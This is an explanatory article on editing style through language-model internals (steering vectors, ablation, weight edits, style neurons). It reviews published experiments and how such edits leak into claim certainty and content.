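# Editing style through the internal components of language models, and what else the edits change

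## What does it mean to edit style inside a language model?

A language model can express the same thought in many styles, and researchers can change the style by altering the numbers computed inside the model as it produces its output. For example, "Administration of the drug may reduce the frequency of migraine" can be written less formally as "The drug may reduce how often people get migraines." Both sentences make the same claim at the same strength. "The drug reduces how often people get migraines" is just as informal and reads a little better, but without "may" the claim is stronger and possibly false. An edit meant only to make the English plainer can therefore change what a patient believes.

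Language models often change how certain a claim sounds when people ask them to reword it. In *From 'May' to 'Is'*, Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026) had five models paraphrase or rewrite single sentences from scientific papers and radiology reports, and another model judged whether each result sounded more or less certain than its source. Certainty changed in 12.5% to 75.3% of the outputs, depending on the model and the task, and most models raised it more often than they lowered it. In one case, a radiology note gave chronic lung disease as one possible explanation of a finding, and the paraphrase stated it as the cause. Human annotators agreed only weakly with one another on these judgments, but the judging model tracked their consensus better than the average annotator did.

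The drift can also go in the opposite direction. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-6-astra to revise paragraphs from computer science papers so that they would hold up under peer review. The model softened 38% of the claims and retracted another 7.9%, though two PhD students found that most of the retractions they checked against the full papers corrected real overstatements. When asked only to polish the text, the model added no more unsupported qualifications than the originals already had.

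In both studies, people changed the wording by giving instructions. Someone who edits a model's internals instead changes a set of numbers, with no instruction to leave the claim alone. Anything that depends on those numbers also changes, and that may include the claim.

### Style, content and a disputed border

Style is how a writer says something, including formality, tone, spelling and sentence structure. Content is what the writer says, including the claims and how strongly the writer makes them. Discourse semantics is the part of content that runs across a text rather than belonging to any single fact, such as how committed the speaker is to a claim, or who is speaking about whom. The "may" in the migraine sentence is one example. The word "people" is another, because changing it to "you" would turn a remark about patients in general into a remark about the reader.

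Wegmann, Aggazzotti and colleagues acknowledge in *A Survey on Representing Linguistic Style* that researchers disagree about where style stops, and that some linguists doubt it can be separated from content at all. Their working definition lets stylistic patterns correlate with meaning as long as they do not mainly measure it. They also mention a stricter test from linguistics, under which two phrasings share a meaning if they are true in exactly the same situations. "May reduce" and "reduces" fail that test because, if a drug turns out to do nothing, "reduces" was false all along, while "may reduce" could have been a fair summary of the evidence.

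Yet many papers treat certainty as part of style. Patel, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *StyleDistance*, list a "certain tone" among 40 features of style and define it by the absence of words such as "might" and "seems". Belem and colleagues take a middle position. They treat certainty as separate from meaning, so that "may cause" and "causes" can express the same proposition, but they think a rewrite should preserve both certainty and meaning. The difficulty of separating the two is clearest in a prompt from *Style over Substance?* (2026), a study of bias in automated peer review. The researchers tell a model to express claims with more conviction and, a few lines later, not to alter the strength of those claims. They allow more conviction only where the original meaning permits, but it is hard to see how a writer could follow both instructions exactly.

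Pronouns can also reflect both style and content. The number and type of personal pronouns help identify an author's style, but *Low-Level Linguistic Controls for Style Transfer and Content Preservation* (2019) points out that they also reflect how characters feature in the text. For example, a novel may lack the word "she" because it has no female characters.

Experiments have not settled whether style can be separated from content. Jafaritazehjani, Lecorvé and colleagues (2020), in *Style versus Content*, trained a range of networks to change the style of a text and keep the rest. They found that improving performance on one goal made performance on another worse, and concluded that style could not usefully be separated from content in those systems. But they tested sentiment, and turning a negative review into a positive one changes the content on almost any definition, so the result is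 weaker evidence about formality or spelling.

An edit's effects can be measured without resolving this dispute. If an edit for formality turns "may reduce" into "reduces", it has also made the claim more certain. The target effect of an edit is the change it makes in the style it was meant to change. Leakage is any other change, which papers also call a side effect, a collateral effect or a cross-effect. (Patel and colleagues use "content leakage" differently, to mean topic information in vectors that should represent only style.) Whether a change counts as leakage depends on the edit's goal, so a rise in certainty is leakage from a formality edit but the target effect of a certainty edit.

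### The parts that an editor can reach

A model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. A series of layers then updates this list one after another, and the list computed at a given layer is called an activation. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and an activation in its main pathway contains 4,096 numbers.

That main pathway is the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the list it receives and adds the result to that list instead of replacing it, so the stream at any depth is a running total of what the layers have contributed so far.

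Attention heads and neurons add most of what a layer contributes to the stream. An attention head brings in information from other tokens, so the activation for "it" can depend on a noun ten words back. A neuron works on one token at a time. It takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the stream, passes that sum through a simple nonlinear function, and adds its own fixed vector to the stream, scaled by the result.

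An editor can intervene at any of these points. In *Dressing Up LLM*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2025) change the output of selected attention heads because they think heads tend to encode attributes of language, while neurons do more of the model's reasoning. In *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, Xu and Sheng (2026) change the weights through which heads and neurons add to the stream.

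A model's output depends on its type. A generating model, such as the one behind a chatbot, uses the last activation to predict the next token, appends that token to the text and runs again. An encoder takes in a sentence and returns a vector, which other programs can use to find similar texts or predict whether two texts have the same author. In *iBERT*, Anand, Alshomary and McKeown (2025) describe an encoder that represents each token as a weighted mixture of separate vectors, with eight kinds of vector in the version they trained. They removed the kinds one at a time and found two that seemed to hold only grammar and tone, but removing either of the two also disturbed unrelated styles. They attributed this to "broader discourse semantics".

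### Directions, and a hypothesis about them

A list of 4,096 numbers is also a point in a space with 4,096 dimensions. A direction is a fixed vector in that space, chosen in the hope that moving an activation along it will change some property of the text. The dot product, h · r, measures how far an activation h already lies along a direction r of length one. It is calculated by multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the products.

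The linear representation hypothesis holds that models encode features of text as directions. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) gives a simple formal version:

h = c₁ + c₂ + … + cₙ

Each concept has its own vector, and the activation is the sum of these vectors. If this description were complete, one could edit style by subtracting the vector for formality and adding another in its place, leaving the other vectors in the sum unchanged.

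The idea that models represent features as directions is a hypothesis, however, and its strong form, that they represent *all* their features this way, is false. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) collects the counterexamples, including language models that arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form, that models represent *some* features as directions, has a good deal of evidence behind it, but almost nothing could refute it, because a believer can always reply that a failed case was not one of the "some". *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) makes the related complaint that the name "linear representation hypothesis" covers a family of hypotheses.

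Lee and colleagues want each claim to specify a model, a place in the model, a feature and a set of data. One of their examples shows why the choice of feature matters. Researchers trained linear classifiers on the activations of a small model that had learned the board game Othello. The classifiers were only 62 to 75% accurate at telling black pieces from white ones, but accuracy rose to 99% when the researchers used the labels "mine" and "yours" for the same board and activations. Similarly, "formality" may or may not match the distinctions a model has learned about formal writing, so a poor result could mean that the information is missing or that the researcher has defined the feature badly.

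Lee and colleagues also distinguish between information that is present in a model's activations and information that the model uses to produce words, which people often confuse. A classifier that picks out formal text from activations proves only that the information is present. To learn whether the model uses it, someone has to change the activation and see what happens to the output.

### Adding and removing

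Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs:

h' = h + a v

Here v is the direction and a is the steering strength. Ablation means removing a component. For a neuron, or for one of the vectors in iBERT, it is enough to set that component to zero. For a direction r of length one, the editor subtracts exactly as much of r as the activation contains:

h' = h − (h · r) r

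For example, suppose an activation has only two numbers, h = (2, 1), and the direction for formality is r = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The activation's formality is then h · r = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.

Steering along r with a strength of 3 gives (2, 1) + (1.8, 2.4) = (3.8, 3.4). The formality of the new activation is 5, which is the old 2 plus the added 3.

Ablation subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6). The formality is now 0.48 − 0.48 = 0.

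A steering edit pushes every activation equally far, including those that were already very formal. Ablation removes however much formality an activation has. Because it stops at zero, it cannot make text informal, at least by this arithmetic. To do that, an editor would steer with a negative a.

Steering for formality raised the first number in the list from 2 to 3.8. If certainty also depended on that number, the edit would have raised certainty too, and the formula would not have shown this side effect.

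### Edited text and edited vectors

The usual standard for judging an edited model's output comes from style transfer, the older task of rewriting a text in another style. Troiano, Velutharambath and Klinger (2021), in *From Theories on Styles to their Transfer in Text*, give three criteria: the output should show the new style, keep the content and read as though a person wrote it. Ma and colleagues score their internal edits in much the same way, by style intensity, preservation of meaning and fluency. Preservation of content is hard to judge. To illustrate a shift from formal to informal, Troiano and colleagues turn "Please, let us know of your needs" into "What do you want?" The rewrite would pass a measure of formality, but a customer might not agree that it says the same thing.

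Small effects can also grow during generation. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so an edit that changes one early word from "may" to "will" can make the rest of the paragraph sound more certain.

Editing an encoded vector produces another vector, not text, so there is no wording or fluency to assess and success has to be measured by distance. For example, Anand and colleagues take the vectors for sarcastic sentences and check whether removing a component brings them closer to the average vector for sentences without sarcasm. To measure leakage, they check how far the same edit moves those vectors relative to the averages for other styles. Removing a "certainty" component from iBERT therefore shows how the encoder arranges texts, but does not produce a less certain sentence. Testing whether a similar edit would change a claim requires a model that generates text.

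### Prompting and fine-tuning

People who want a certain style from a model usually ask for it in the prompt or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on examples. Ma and colleagues argue that a description rarely captures a whole style, that including examples makes the prompt long, and that fine-tuning requires separate training for each character in, say, a video game. An internal edit doesn't require retraining the model and adds nothing to the prompt.

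Xu and Sheng compared the three approaches on Llama 3 8B and averaged the results over eight "styles", which included the languages Chinese and French as well as happy, concise and poetic. Their internal edit amplifies a style direction in the model's weights. For fine-tuning, they used direct preference optimization, which trains a model on preferred responses. They had GPT-4 grade the quality of the answers and classify whether each one was in the requested style.

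| Method | Quality (out of 10) | Answers in the requested style |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged model | 7.89 | 0% |
| Prompt | 7.62 | 99% |
| Fine-tuning | 7.71 | 82% |
| Internal edit at its best strength | 7.13 | 95% |

In Xu and Sheng's results for single styles, prompting scores higher than their edit on both quality and keeping to the style, although they write that the edit matches prompting on the first and clearly beats it on the second. The edit does better on blends. It reached 95% on a mixture of pessimistic and poetic styles, compared with 75% for a prompt asking for mixed styles.

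GPT-4 might not lower its quality grade when an edit drops a "may", so these scores don't show whether any of the three methods causes leakage. Prompting causes leakage too. When Belem and colleagues added instructions to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the certainty of the original, the share of scientific paraphrases with altered certainty fell only from 50.6% to 40.1%. An internal edit that occasionally changes certainty may still do better than prompting.

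## How is a style direction found and added?

The usual way to find a style direction is to average a model's activations over texts that have the style, and subtract the average over texts that lack it. Researchers call this the difference of means. For formality, the procedure goes as follows:

1. Collect formal texts and informal ones.
2. Run each text through the model and record its activations at one or more layers, either averaging over the tokens or keeping only the last one.
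3. Average the results for the formal texts, do the same for the informal texts, and subtract.
4. Choose the layers to edit and the steering strength, usually by trying several settings on examples kept aside for this.
5. Steer with the direction at those layers while the model writes.

As a formula, the third step is

v = mean(h for formal texts) − mean(h for informal texts)

A formal letter and an informal one differ in topic, length, names and much else. Most of these incidental differences average out over many texts. Subtracting one set's average from the other's leaves whatever differs consistently between them, which should include formality but may include other things.

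Unless the editor changes the length of v, a strength of 1 adds the full average difference between informal and formal texts, and a strength of 0.5 adds half of it.

### Trained vectors and recorded ones

The method developed from two earlier ideas. In 2022, Subramani and colleagues trained vectors that made an unmodified model write a chosen sentence from an empty prompt. In 2023, Turner and colleagues avoided training by subtracting the activations for one prompt from those for another, such as "love" and "hate". In *Style Vectors for Steering Generative Large Language Models* (2024), Konen, Jentzsch and colleagues extended both ideas from single sentences to whole styles and compared the two approaches.

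The experiments used Alpaca-7B, a chatbot built on Meta's first Llama model, and three collections of text. The first held 542,000 Yelp restaurant reviews, labelled positive or negative. The second held about 5,000 Reddit comments from the GoEmotions dataset, sorted into six emotions. The third paired 18,395 Shakespearean sentences with modern versions.

To train a vector for one sentence, they started from random numbers, added them to the activations at a layer, compared the model's output with the sentence, and adjusted the numbers to reduce the error, repeating this up to 400 times. To get an activation-based vector, they ran the sentence through the model once and recorded the layer's activations. Either way, they then averaged the vectors for the target style and subtracted the average for all the other styles in the collection.

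Training the vectors on a single A100 graphics processor took 150 hours each for Yelp and Shakespeare and about 100 hours for GoEmotions, even with sentences of at most 50 characters and only three layers. This produced 470, 491 and 89 usable vectors, respectively. Recording activations took at most 8 hours per collection and covered every sample.

Vectors taken from activations take less compute than trained vectors, and they were mostly better too. Konen and colleagues trained classifiers to recognise the style from each kind of vector, and scored them on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For Shakespearean against modern English, the scores were up to 0.96 with activations and 0.80 with trained vectors. Trained vectors scored higher only on emotions, 0.82 to 0.74, when both methods used the same 89 comments. With all the comments, activations reached 0.90. Trained emotion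 vectors also degraded the text at lower strengths. From about 0.75, the output was mostly repeated keywords, and one character description became "an elderly woman with a sadly sadly sadly sadly".

The team edited layers 18 to 20 because trained vectors had worked best there in a small preliminary test. The classifiers' scores for Yelp sentiment were also almost perfect at those layers, but they had already reached 0.97 by layer three, so they gave little reason to prefer one layer over another. The scores also showed only that the information was present, not that the model uses it.

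Later work supports steering in the middle of the network more than it supports those particular layers. Popp, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Steering Vectors and Adapter Weights for Few-Shot Author-Style Transfer*, also settled on layers 18 to 20 in a version of Qwen3-4B, which has 36 layers. Tran, Bao and Carpuat (2026), in *Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?*, steered layers 11 to 31 of Qwen3-4B.

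Konen and colleagues tested their vectors on 99 prompts. Steering made no notable difference to the answers to 50 factual questions, such as who painted the Mona Lisa. It worked on the other 49 prompts, which left room for opinion or invention, but it often changed the content as well as the tone. Asked for a holiday anecdote, the model described a relaxing beach trip with family when steered towards the positive, and racist abuse and a physical attack when steered towards the negative. The second answer is more negative mainly because worse things happen in it. Similarly, a Shakespearean definition of happiness mentioned a soul that "duly commends itself to the Lord", while the modern version had no religion in it.

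### What human readers noticed

Konen's team scored the style of these texts with automatic classifiers. Two years later, several of the same researchers asked people to judge style in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models* (Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues, 2026). They computed emotion vectors from about 54,000 GoEmotions comments and added them at every layer of an "uncensored" variant of Llama 3 8B.

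They tested anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness and surprise at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35, with 19 prompts. They recruited 227 people and kept 190 after excluding those who failed a test of recognising emotion in text or rushed through the survey. All were native English speakers. Ten people took each prompt and rated all 48 of its texts from 0 to 7 on each of the six emotions and on comprehensibility.

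The table gives the average ratings for three of the target emotions, each followed by the comprehensibility of the same texts.

| Strength | Anger | Comprehensibility | Disgust | Comprehensibility | Fear | Comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.91 | 5.91 | 0.75 | 5.83 | 0.85 | 5.79 |
| 0.05 | 1.11 | 5.90 | 0.78 | 5.86 | 1.35 | 5.78 |
| 0.10 | 1.97 | 5.79 | 1.32 | 5.87 | 2.29 | 5.84 |
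| 0.15 | 1.63 | 5.66 | 1.98 | 5.70 | 2.17 | 5.69 |
| 0.20 | 2.34 | 5.58 | 3.21 | 4.97 | 2.53 | 5.43 |
| 0.25 | 2.95 | 5.16 | 4.54 | 4.66 | 4.03 | 5.22 |
| 0.30 | 3.36 | 5.00 | 4.60 | 3.47 | 4.50 | 4.90 |
| 0.35 | 3.10 | 4.10 | 4.86 | 2.77 | 4.80 | 4.11 |

Joy rose from 2.57 to 4.63 at a strength of 0.30 and then fell to 3.83. Sadness rose from 1.35 to 3.68 and then fell slightly to 3.54. Surprise did not respond and ended slightly lower than it began.

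Diallo and colleagues conclude that text quality declines only above a strength of about 0.15. Disgust and surprise caused the steepest declines, while joy and sadness did little harm until the highest strengths. But at 0.15 the target emotions had risen by only about a point on a seven-point scale, so much of the emotional effect came at strengths that also reduced text quality. At 0.25, fear had risen by more than three points and comprehensibility had fallen by about half a point. Raising the strength for disgust from 0.25 to 0.35 added almost no disgust but lowered comprehensibility by nearly two points.

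Individual readers disagreed considerably, but averages over ten readers were fairly reliable for every emotion except surprise. The correlation between these averages and an automatic emotion classifier's scores was above 0.97 for disgust, fear and sadness, 0.81 for joy, 0.76 for anger and 0.16 for surprise, with a mean of 0.776. The paper's abstract presents that mean as agreement about text *quality*, but the calculation uses the emotion ratings. Each correlation also rests on only eight pairs of averages, and two sets of scores that both rise with strength will correlate well even if they differ in detail. For quality, the researchers compared readers' quality ratings with scores from the model that had written the texts, and both began to fall at about the same strength.

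People also noticed that steering towards one emotion could strengthen others. At the highest strength, they rated texts steered towards anger 3.10 for anger and 2.68 for disgust. Steering towards fear also made texts seem sadder. The classifier generally detected a rise only in the target emotion, although it misclassified much of the anger as disgust.

Nobody asked the readers whether the content had changed. In Diallo and colleagues' examples it does change, although they describe style as a filter that leaves the facts alone. In the unsteered account of a family's day in the 1980s, the father has an office job and everyone shares stories over spaghetti. With sadness at 0.35, the father works long hours in a factory for little pay, and the children wear the same old clothes because the family cannot afford new ones.

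### The contrast decides what the vector contains

Some of this extra content can come from the texts chosen for the subtraction. Suppose an activation has two numbers, the first tracking formality and the second talk about business. Two formal memos have activations (3, 2) and (5, 4), which average (4, 3). Two informal messages about the weekend have (1, 0) and (1, 2), which average (1, 1). The difference is (3, 2), so adding this "formality" vector also pushes a text towards business. If the informal messages had discussed the same business as the memos, their activations might have been (1, 2) and (1, 4), with an average of (1, 3). The difference would have been (3, 0), which is formality alone.

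Konen and colleagues saw something like this with their Yelp vectors. When they steered the model towards positive sentiment at a strength of 1.2, it described a typical family day in 1980 as a delicious breakfast, a great home-made lunch and a dinner full of flavours. They attribute this to the restaurant reviews, but the negative reviews were about restaurants too, and a topic equally common in both sets should have cancelled out. The food probably remained because happy customers write more about it, while unhappy ones write more about the waiter or the bill.

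Researchers often contrast prompts instead of finished texts, and the prompts can differ in more than style. For formality, *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) pairs "Draft a professional email summarizing quarterly performance" with "Text a friend about how the quarter went." These prompts have roughly the same subject but differ in medium and recipient. For sentiment, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) pairs being happy because it is sunny with being unhappy because it is raining, so the weather changes along with the mood.

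Researchers can contrast texts in a style with the model's ordinary output instead of with texts in the opposite style. For *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026) had a model generate 500 texts showing a trait such as joy. They contrasted these with either 500 texts showing the opposite trait or 500 that the model to be steered wrote from an empty prompt. Subtracting sad texts gives a direction from sadness to joy, while subtracting the unprompted texts gives a direction from the model's ordinary output to joy, including whatever else distinguishes joyful texts from that output.

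Paired rewrites give tighter control, because the two texts are supposed to share their content. Tran and colleagues take a sample of an author's writing and ask a model to reverse one aspect of its style, for example by making figurative language literal. They then subtract the activations of the rewrite from those of the original. To check whether only the intended aspect had changed, they had GPT-4.1 score 200 rewrites per aspect for changes along six dimensions. The intended aspect changed most in 98.5% of the rewrites for vocabulary, 93.5% for tone and 87% for syntax, but in only 63.5% for perspective and 25.5% for structure. Paired rewrites isolate a feature least well when it is close to discourse semantics, because changing who is speaking or how an argument runs usually changes other things too.

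### One author against a neutral model

A particular person's style has no obvious opposite. Comparing one author with other authors leaves the author's favourite topics in the vector. In *Personalized Text Generation with Contrastive Activation Steering*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) instead compare each text by a user with a model's answer to the same request. They call this method StyleVector. If the user wrote a headline for an article, for example, GPT-3.5-turbo writes another for the same article. They run both texts through Llama 2 7B, record the activation at the last token of each, and average the difference between the two activations over everything the user has written.

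They also tried two more elaborate ways of extracting a direction. One trains a classifier to separate the user's texts from the neutral ones and takes the direction in which its confidence rises. The other uses the direction along which the pairs differ most. Both worked, but they kept the plain average because it did very well. Steering worked best from about layer 15 onwards.

The benefit depended heavily on the task. ROUGE-L, a score for how much the steered output overlaps with what the user actually wrote, rose from 0.109 to 0.137 for titles of scholarly papers and from 0.251 to 0.283 for tweets, but only from 0.2056 to 0.2060 for abstracts. The storage savings were clearer. Steering needed 0.01 megabytes per user, while a fine-tuned adapter, a small set of extra weights, needed 17.

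Overlap does not separate style from content, though. One user's headlines were full of colons and phrases such as "tips for". For an article about teenagers and the internet, the steered model wrote "Keeping Your Teen Safe Online: Tips and Strategies for Parents". The colon is style, but "tips" partly describes what the article offers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their subtraction may not fully separate style from content. In *SteerX* (2025), other researchers object that a user's whole history includes material unrelated to the user's preferences, and they try to pick out the relevant tokens before computing a vector.

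People wrote all the user texts and a chatbot wrote all the neutral ones, so a user's vector may also point partly from machine writing towards human writing in general. Zhang and colleagues found that classifiers could tell a user's texts from the neutral ones at every layer, with scores above 0.85. They take this as evidence that the model encodes personal style, but the classifiers could also have separated the texts by detecting which ones a chatbot wrote.

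Popp and colleagues applied the same kind of contrast to scientific abstracts. They had the model write a neutral abstract from an outline of each paper, then subtracted the activations for that abstract from those for the author's own. This matched or beat the 2024 method of contrasting one style with all the others. Their checks also show that an author's style is hard to score separately from the topic. A classifier identified the author of 53.2% of the real abstracts, where guessing would give 0.5%. It also matched 31.0% of the neutral abstracts to the original author, although these kept only the topic and not the author's style.

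They also trained a network to predict a steering vector from three of an author's abstracts. Its vectors were nearly at right angles to the ones from subtraction, yet both kinds scored about equally well on style. Since the classifier relies partly on topic, similar scores don't prove that the two kinds of vector had the same effect on style. Still, the result suggests that several different vectors may steer toward the same style.

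### From no effect to broken text

Strengths from different papers are not directly comparable. Diallo and colleagues used a strength of 0.15 at every layer, and the additions accumulate in the residual stream. Konen and colleagues used a strength of 1 but steered only three layers. The effect also depends on the length of the vector and the number of tokens steered.

The general effect of increasing a direction's strength is more consistent. Taimeskhanov and colleagues used a simplified model to predict this effect and tested the predictions on eleven real models. The share of outputs that show the target trait mostly follows an S-shaped curve, changing little at first, then rising rapidly, then levelling off. This fits the human ratings of disgust, which hardly changed at a strength of 0.05 and more than doubled between 0.15 and 0.25.

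The damage follows a different curve. The researchers measured it by cross-entropy, which is higher the worse a model predicts ordinary text. For a small strength a, the increase is approximately

increase in cross-entropy ≈ c a²

where c depends on how unevenly the direction favours some next tokens over others. Doubling a small strength therefore quadruples the damage. If the direction raised every token's score equally, c would be zero, but the edit would also do nothing. Steering works by favouring some words over others, and in this simplified model that same preference makes predictions of ordinary text worse.

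At very high strengths, the prompt stops mattering, because the model rescales its final activation to a standard size before choosing a token. For example, adding the direction (0.6, 0.8) to the activation (2, 1) at a strength of 100 gives (62, 81), which becomes about (0.61, 0.79) when rescaled to length one. This is almost exactly the direction itself, and nearly any other starting activation would end up close to it too. The same few tokens therefore become the most likely, whatever the user asked. When Taimeskhanov and colleagues steered towards joy at a strength of 200, the likeliest next words included "happiness", "ecstatic" and "laughter".

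A series of headphone reviews from Konen and colleagues shows the stages. (They label it as steering towards negative sentiment, but every review is glowing.) The prompt asks the model to review headphones that the *user* bought. At strengths of 0 and 0.6, the model writes as a pleased owner. At 1.2 it writes, "I love the pair of headphones you got!" At 1.9 it repeats the word "great". The review at 1.2 is fluent, but the model now addresses the owner instead of writing as the owner. A measure of fluency would miss this change, though one example cannot show that steering caused it.

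Steering can also make text worse without turning it into nonsense. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), one method of steering towards compassion lengthened answers from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at high strengths, while steering towards honesty left the length stable.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues suggest choosing a strength by first finding the point at which output degenerates, then looking below it for the strength that brings out the trait most within a fixed limit on lost quality. Tran and colleagues found that their style score peaked at a strength near 0.5, after which similarity of meaning to the source fell sharply. Because the best strength varies between texts, they search for one for each text, raising it until the output starts repeating itself or fails to end, then lowering it. Their search also penalises large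 departures from the unsteered model's predictions. Neither method specifically checks whether words like "may" are preserved.

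## What happens when a style component is removed?

Steering shows whether a direction can bring out a style, while removal tests whether the model depends on that direction to produce it. If it does, removing the direction should weaken the style. Researchers have removed directions from models' weights and switched off single neurons. Switching off neurons sometimes appeared to strengthen the style instead.

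### Removing a direction from the weights

An editor who projects a direction out of the activations has to do so at every token. Xu and Sheng build the change into the weights instead. Each block of attention heads or neurons ends with a weight matrix W, which turns the block's internal numbers x into the vector Wx that the block adds to the residual stream. They replace W with

W' = W ± a r rᵀ W

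where r is a style direction of length one and a is the strength. Multiplying by x shows what the block now adds to the stream:

W'x = Wx ± a (r · Wx) r

The dot product r · Wx is the amount the block writes along r before the edit. The edit multiplies that amount by 1 + a or 1 − a and doesn't change the part of the output that is orthogonal (at right angles) to r. With the minus sign and a = 1, the multiplier is zero, so the block can no longer write along r. Researchers call this weight orthogonalization because every output of the new matrix is orthogonal to r. With the minus sign and a above 1, the multiplier is negative and the component along r reverses. The plus sign amplifies the component along r.

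The table compares these edits with adding a constant vector, for blocks that originally wrote 2, 0 or −2 along r.

| Edit | Originally 2 | Originally 0 | Originally −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minus, a = 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minus, a = 1.4 | −0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Plus, a = 1.2 | 4.4 | 0 | −4.4 |
| Adding 3r | 5 | 3 | 1 |

A constant vector pushes every block's output towards the style by the same amount. The plus edit, by contrast, does nothing to a block that writes nothing along r, and it makes a block that was pushing away from the style push away harder. This fits the results of Xu and Sheng, whose edits could produce broad styles but not a convincing botanist who specialises in subtropical orchids. They conclude that such edits can only activate patterns the model already has.

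*Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) derives an edit of the same form from two requirements. The change should affect a component's output only along the steering direction, and it should be largest on the inputs for which the component already writes most along that direction. But the method gives each attention head and neuron its own edit strength, to avoid amplifying those that oppose the style. It strengthens components that on average write towards the direction, weakens those that write against it, and leaves those with little connection to it unchanged.

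Removing a direction completely may not leave a text neutral. Suppose formal texts average 10 along r and informal ones average 6. Setting the amount to 0 puts a text further from the formal ones than informal texts normally are. Srivastav (2026), in *Steering the Language Axis*, deals with this problem in experiments on which language a model writes in, by subtracting only the deviation from an average:

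h' = h − ((h − μ) · r) r

Here μ is the average activation over texts in both languages. In the formality example, with equal numbers of formal and informal texts, this version would give every text a value of 8, halfway between the two styles.

### The edit on eight styles

To find their directions, Xu and Sheng ran 10,000 ordinary instructions through each model with and without a system prompt describing the style. For each layer, they took the difference between the two runs at the last token. They had GPT-4 choose the layer whose direction worked best, and used that one direction to edit every block. They tested the edited models on 320 prompts from Vicuna, a set of questions for chatbots.

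The result depended heavily on the strength. Llama 3 8B scored 7.13 for quality and 95% for style with the best values, which were between 1.1 and 1.4, but only 5.23 and 45% at exactly 1.0. GPT-4 was instructed to also consider style when scoring quality, so missing the style may explain part of the lower quality score.

Xu and Sheng do not state which sign produced these scores, so it is unclear whether the experiment amplified a style component or reversed one. They write of "injecting" a style, which suggests the plus sign. In that case, the best strengths multiplied the component by 2.1 to 2.4, and doubling it worked much worse. That gap is surprising, although small differences can build up over 32 layers. With the minus sign, a strength of 1.0 would delete the component and anything higher would reverse it. Reversing it could also bring out a style if the component in the unedited model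 pointed away from that style.

Prompting did better than the edit on average and also for poetic style alone, where it reached 97% adherence and the edit reached 92%. The edit's clearest advantage was in long conversations. When the model could read only the latest 8,192 tokens, the prompted model could no longer read the system prompt after about 36 turns and lost the style, while the edited model kept to it more than 98% of the time.

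Xu and Sheng also checked whether the edit had damaged the models' knowledge. Most benchmark scores fell by about a point or less, but TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, fell from 59.1 to 55.6 on Llama 3 8B and from 60.2 to 56.8 on Qwen2.5-7B. They suggest that the edit makes the models slightly more willing to state things confidently without checking them. If so, the style edit also changed how confident the models sound. The TruthfulQA scores cannot confirm this, because they measure whether answers are true, and an answer can become less true without sounding more confident.

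Steady scores on the other benchmarks are weak evidence that the text was unharmed. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) added or subtracted directions for traits such as humour in the activations of two models. Suppressing a trait too strongly made the text less coherent, although adding one did more damage. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell by no more than 0.5% for five of the six traits, even at strengths that made the text incoherent.

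### Switching off neurons for one style

In *Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer*, Lai, Hangya and Fraser (2024) switched off style neurons in Llama 3 8B to help it rewrite sentences in a different style. They believe they were the first to try this with a language model. The unedited model often copied its input, returning 34% of polite sentences unchanged when asked to make them impolite.

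One method switches off the neurons for the source style to make the model more likely to use words from the target style. It finds those neurons by running texts in each style through the model and listing the neurons with the highest activations for each style, then dropping any neuron that appears on both lists. The lists tested ranged from 500 to 10,000 neurons.

The last step, excluding shared neurons, matters because many neurons respond to both styles. When Lai and colleagues applied an existing method for finding language neurons to Democratic and Republican texts, nearly 95% of the neurons it selected for the two styles were the same, compared with about 25% for Chinese and English. Excluding the shared neurons improved style accuracy in 11 of 12 kinds of rewriting. For example, accuracy in turning Shakespearean sentences into modern ones rose from 55.8% to 63.0%.

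The next table shows what happened when they switched off the remaining neurons. The percentages are the share of rewrites that a classifier placed in the target style. The numbers in brackets are perplexities, which measure how unpredictable the text is to GPT-2, an older OpenAI language model. Lower perplexity suggests more fluent text.

| Rewrite | Unedited model | Source-style neurons off | Target-style neurons off |
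|---|---|---|---|
| Informal to formal | 80.0% (92.5) | 80.5% (104.2) | 76.3% (113.1) |
| Formal to informal | 11.2% (87.7) | 13.6% (96.8) | 8.5% (106.2) |
| Impolite to polite | 79.5% (105.4) | 80.1% (127.3) | 65.5% (136.1) |
| Polite to impolite | 14.8% (92.3) | 19.4% (105.1) | 9.3% (112.5) |

Switching off source-style neurons helped by 0.5 to 4.6 percentage points, while switching off target-style neurons hurt by 2.7 to 14 points. General damage to the model can't easily explain both results, because they go in opposite directions. Here, neurons that responded to a style also helped produce it. But both edits made the text less fluent. Lai and colleagues found that the model tended to string together target-style words without forming a proper sentence.

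To repair this, they adapted DoLa, a method that other researchers had designed to make answers more factual. A model's next-word probabilities can be read off at any layer, not just the last. At each step, the method compares the final probabilities with those from whichever of a few late layers differs from them most, and scores each reasonably likely word by

score = log(final probability / earlier probability)

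Lai and colleagues say that this restrains target-style words that become likely only in the last few layers because of the missing neurons. But the formula seems to favour sudden rises, since a word whose probability goes from 1% to 10% scores about 2.3, while a word that stays at 30% scores 0.

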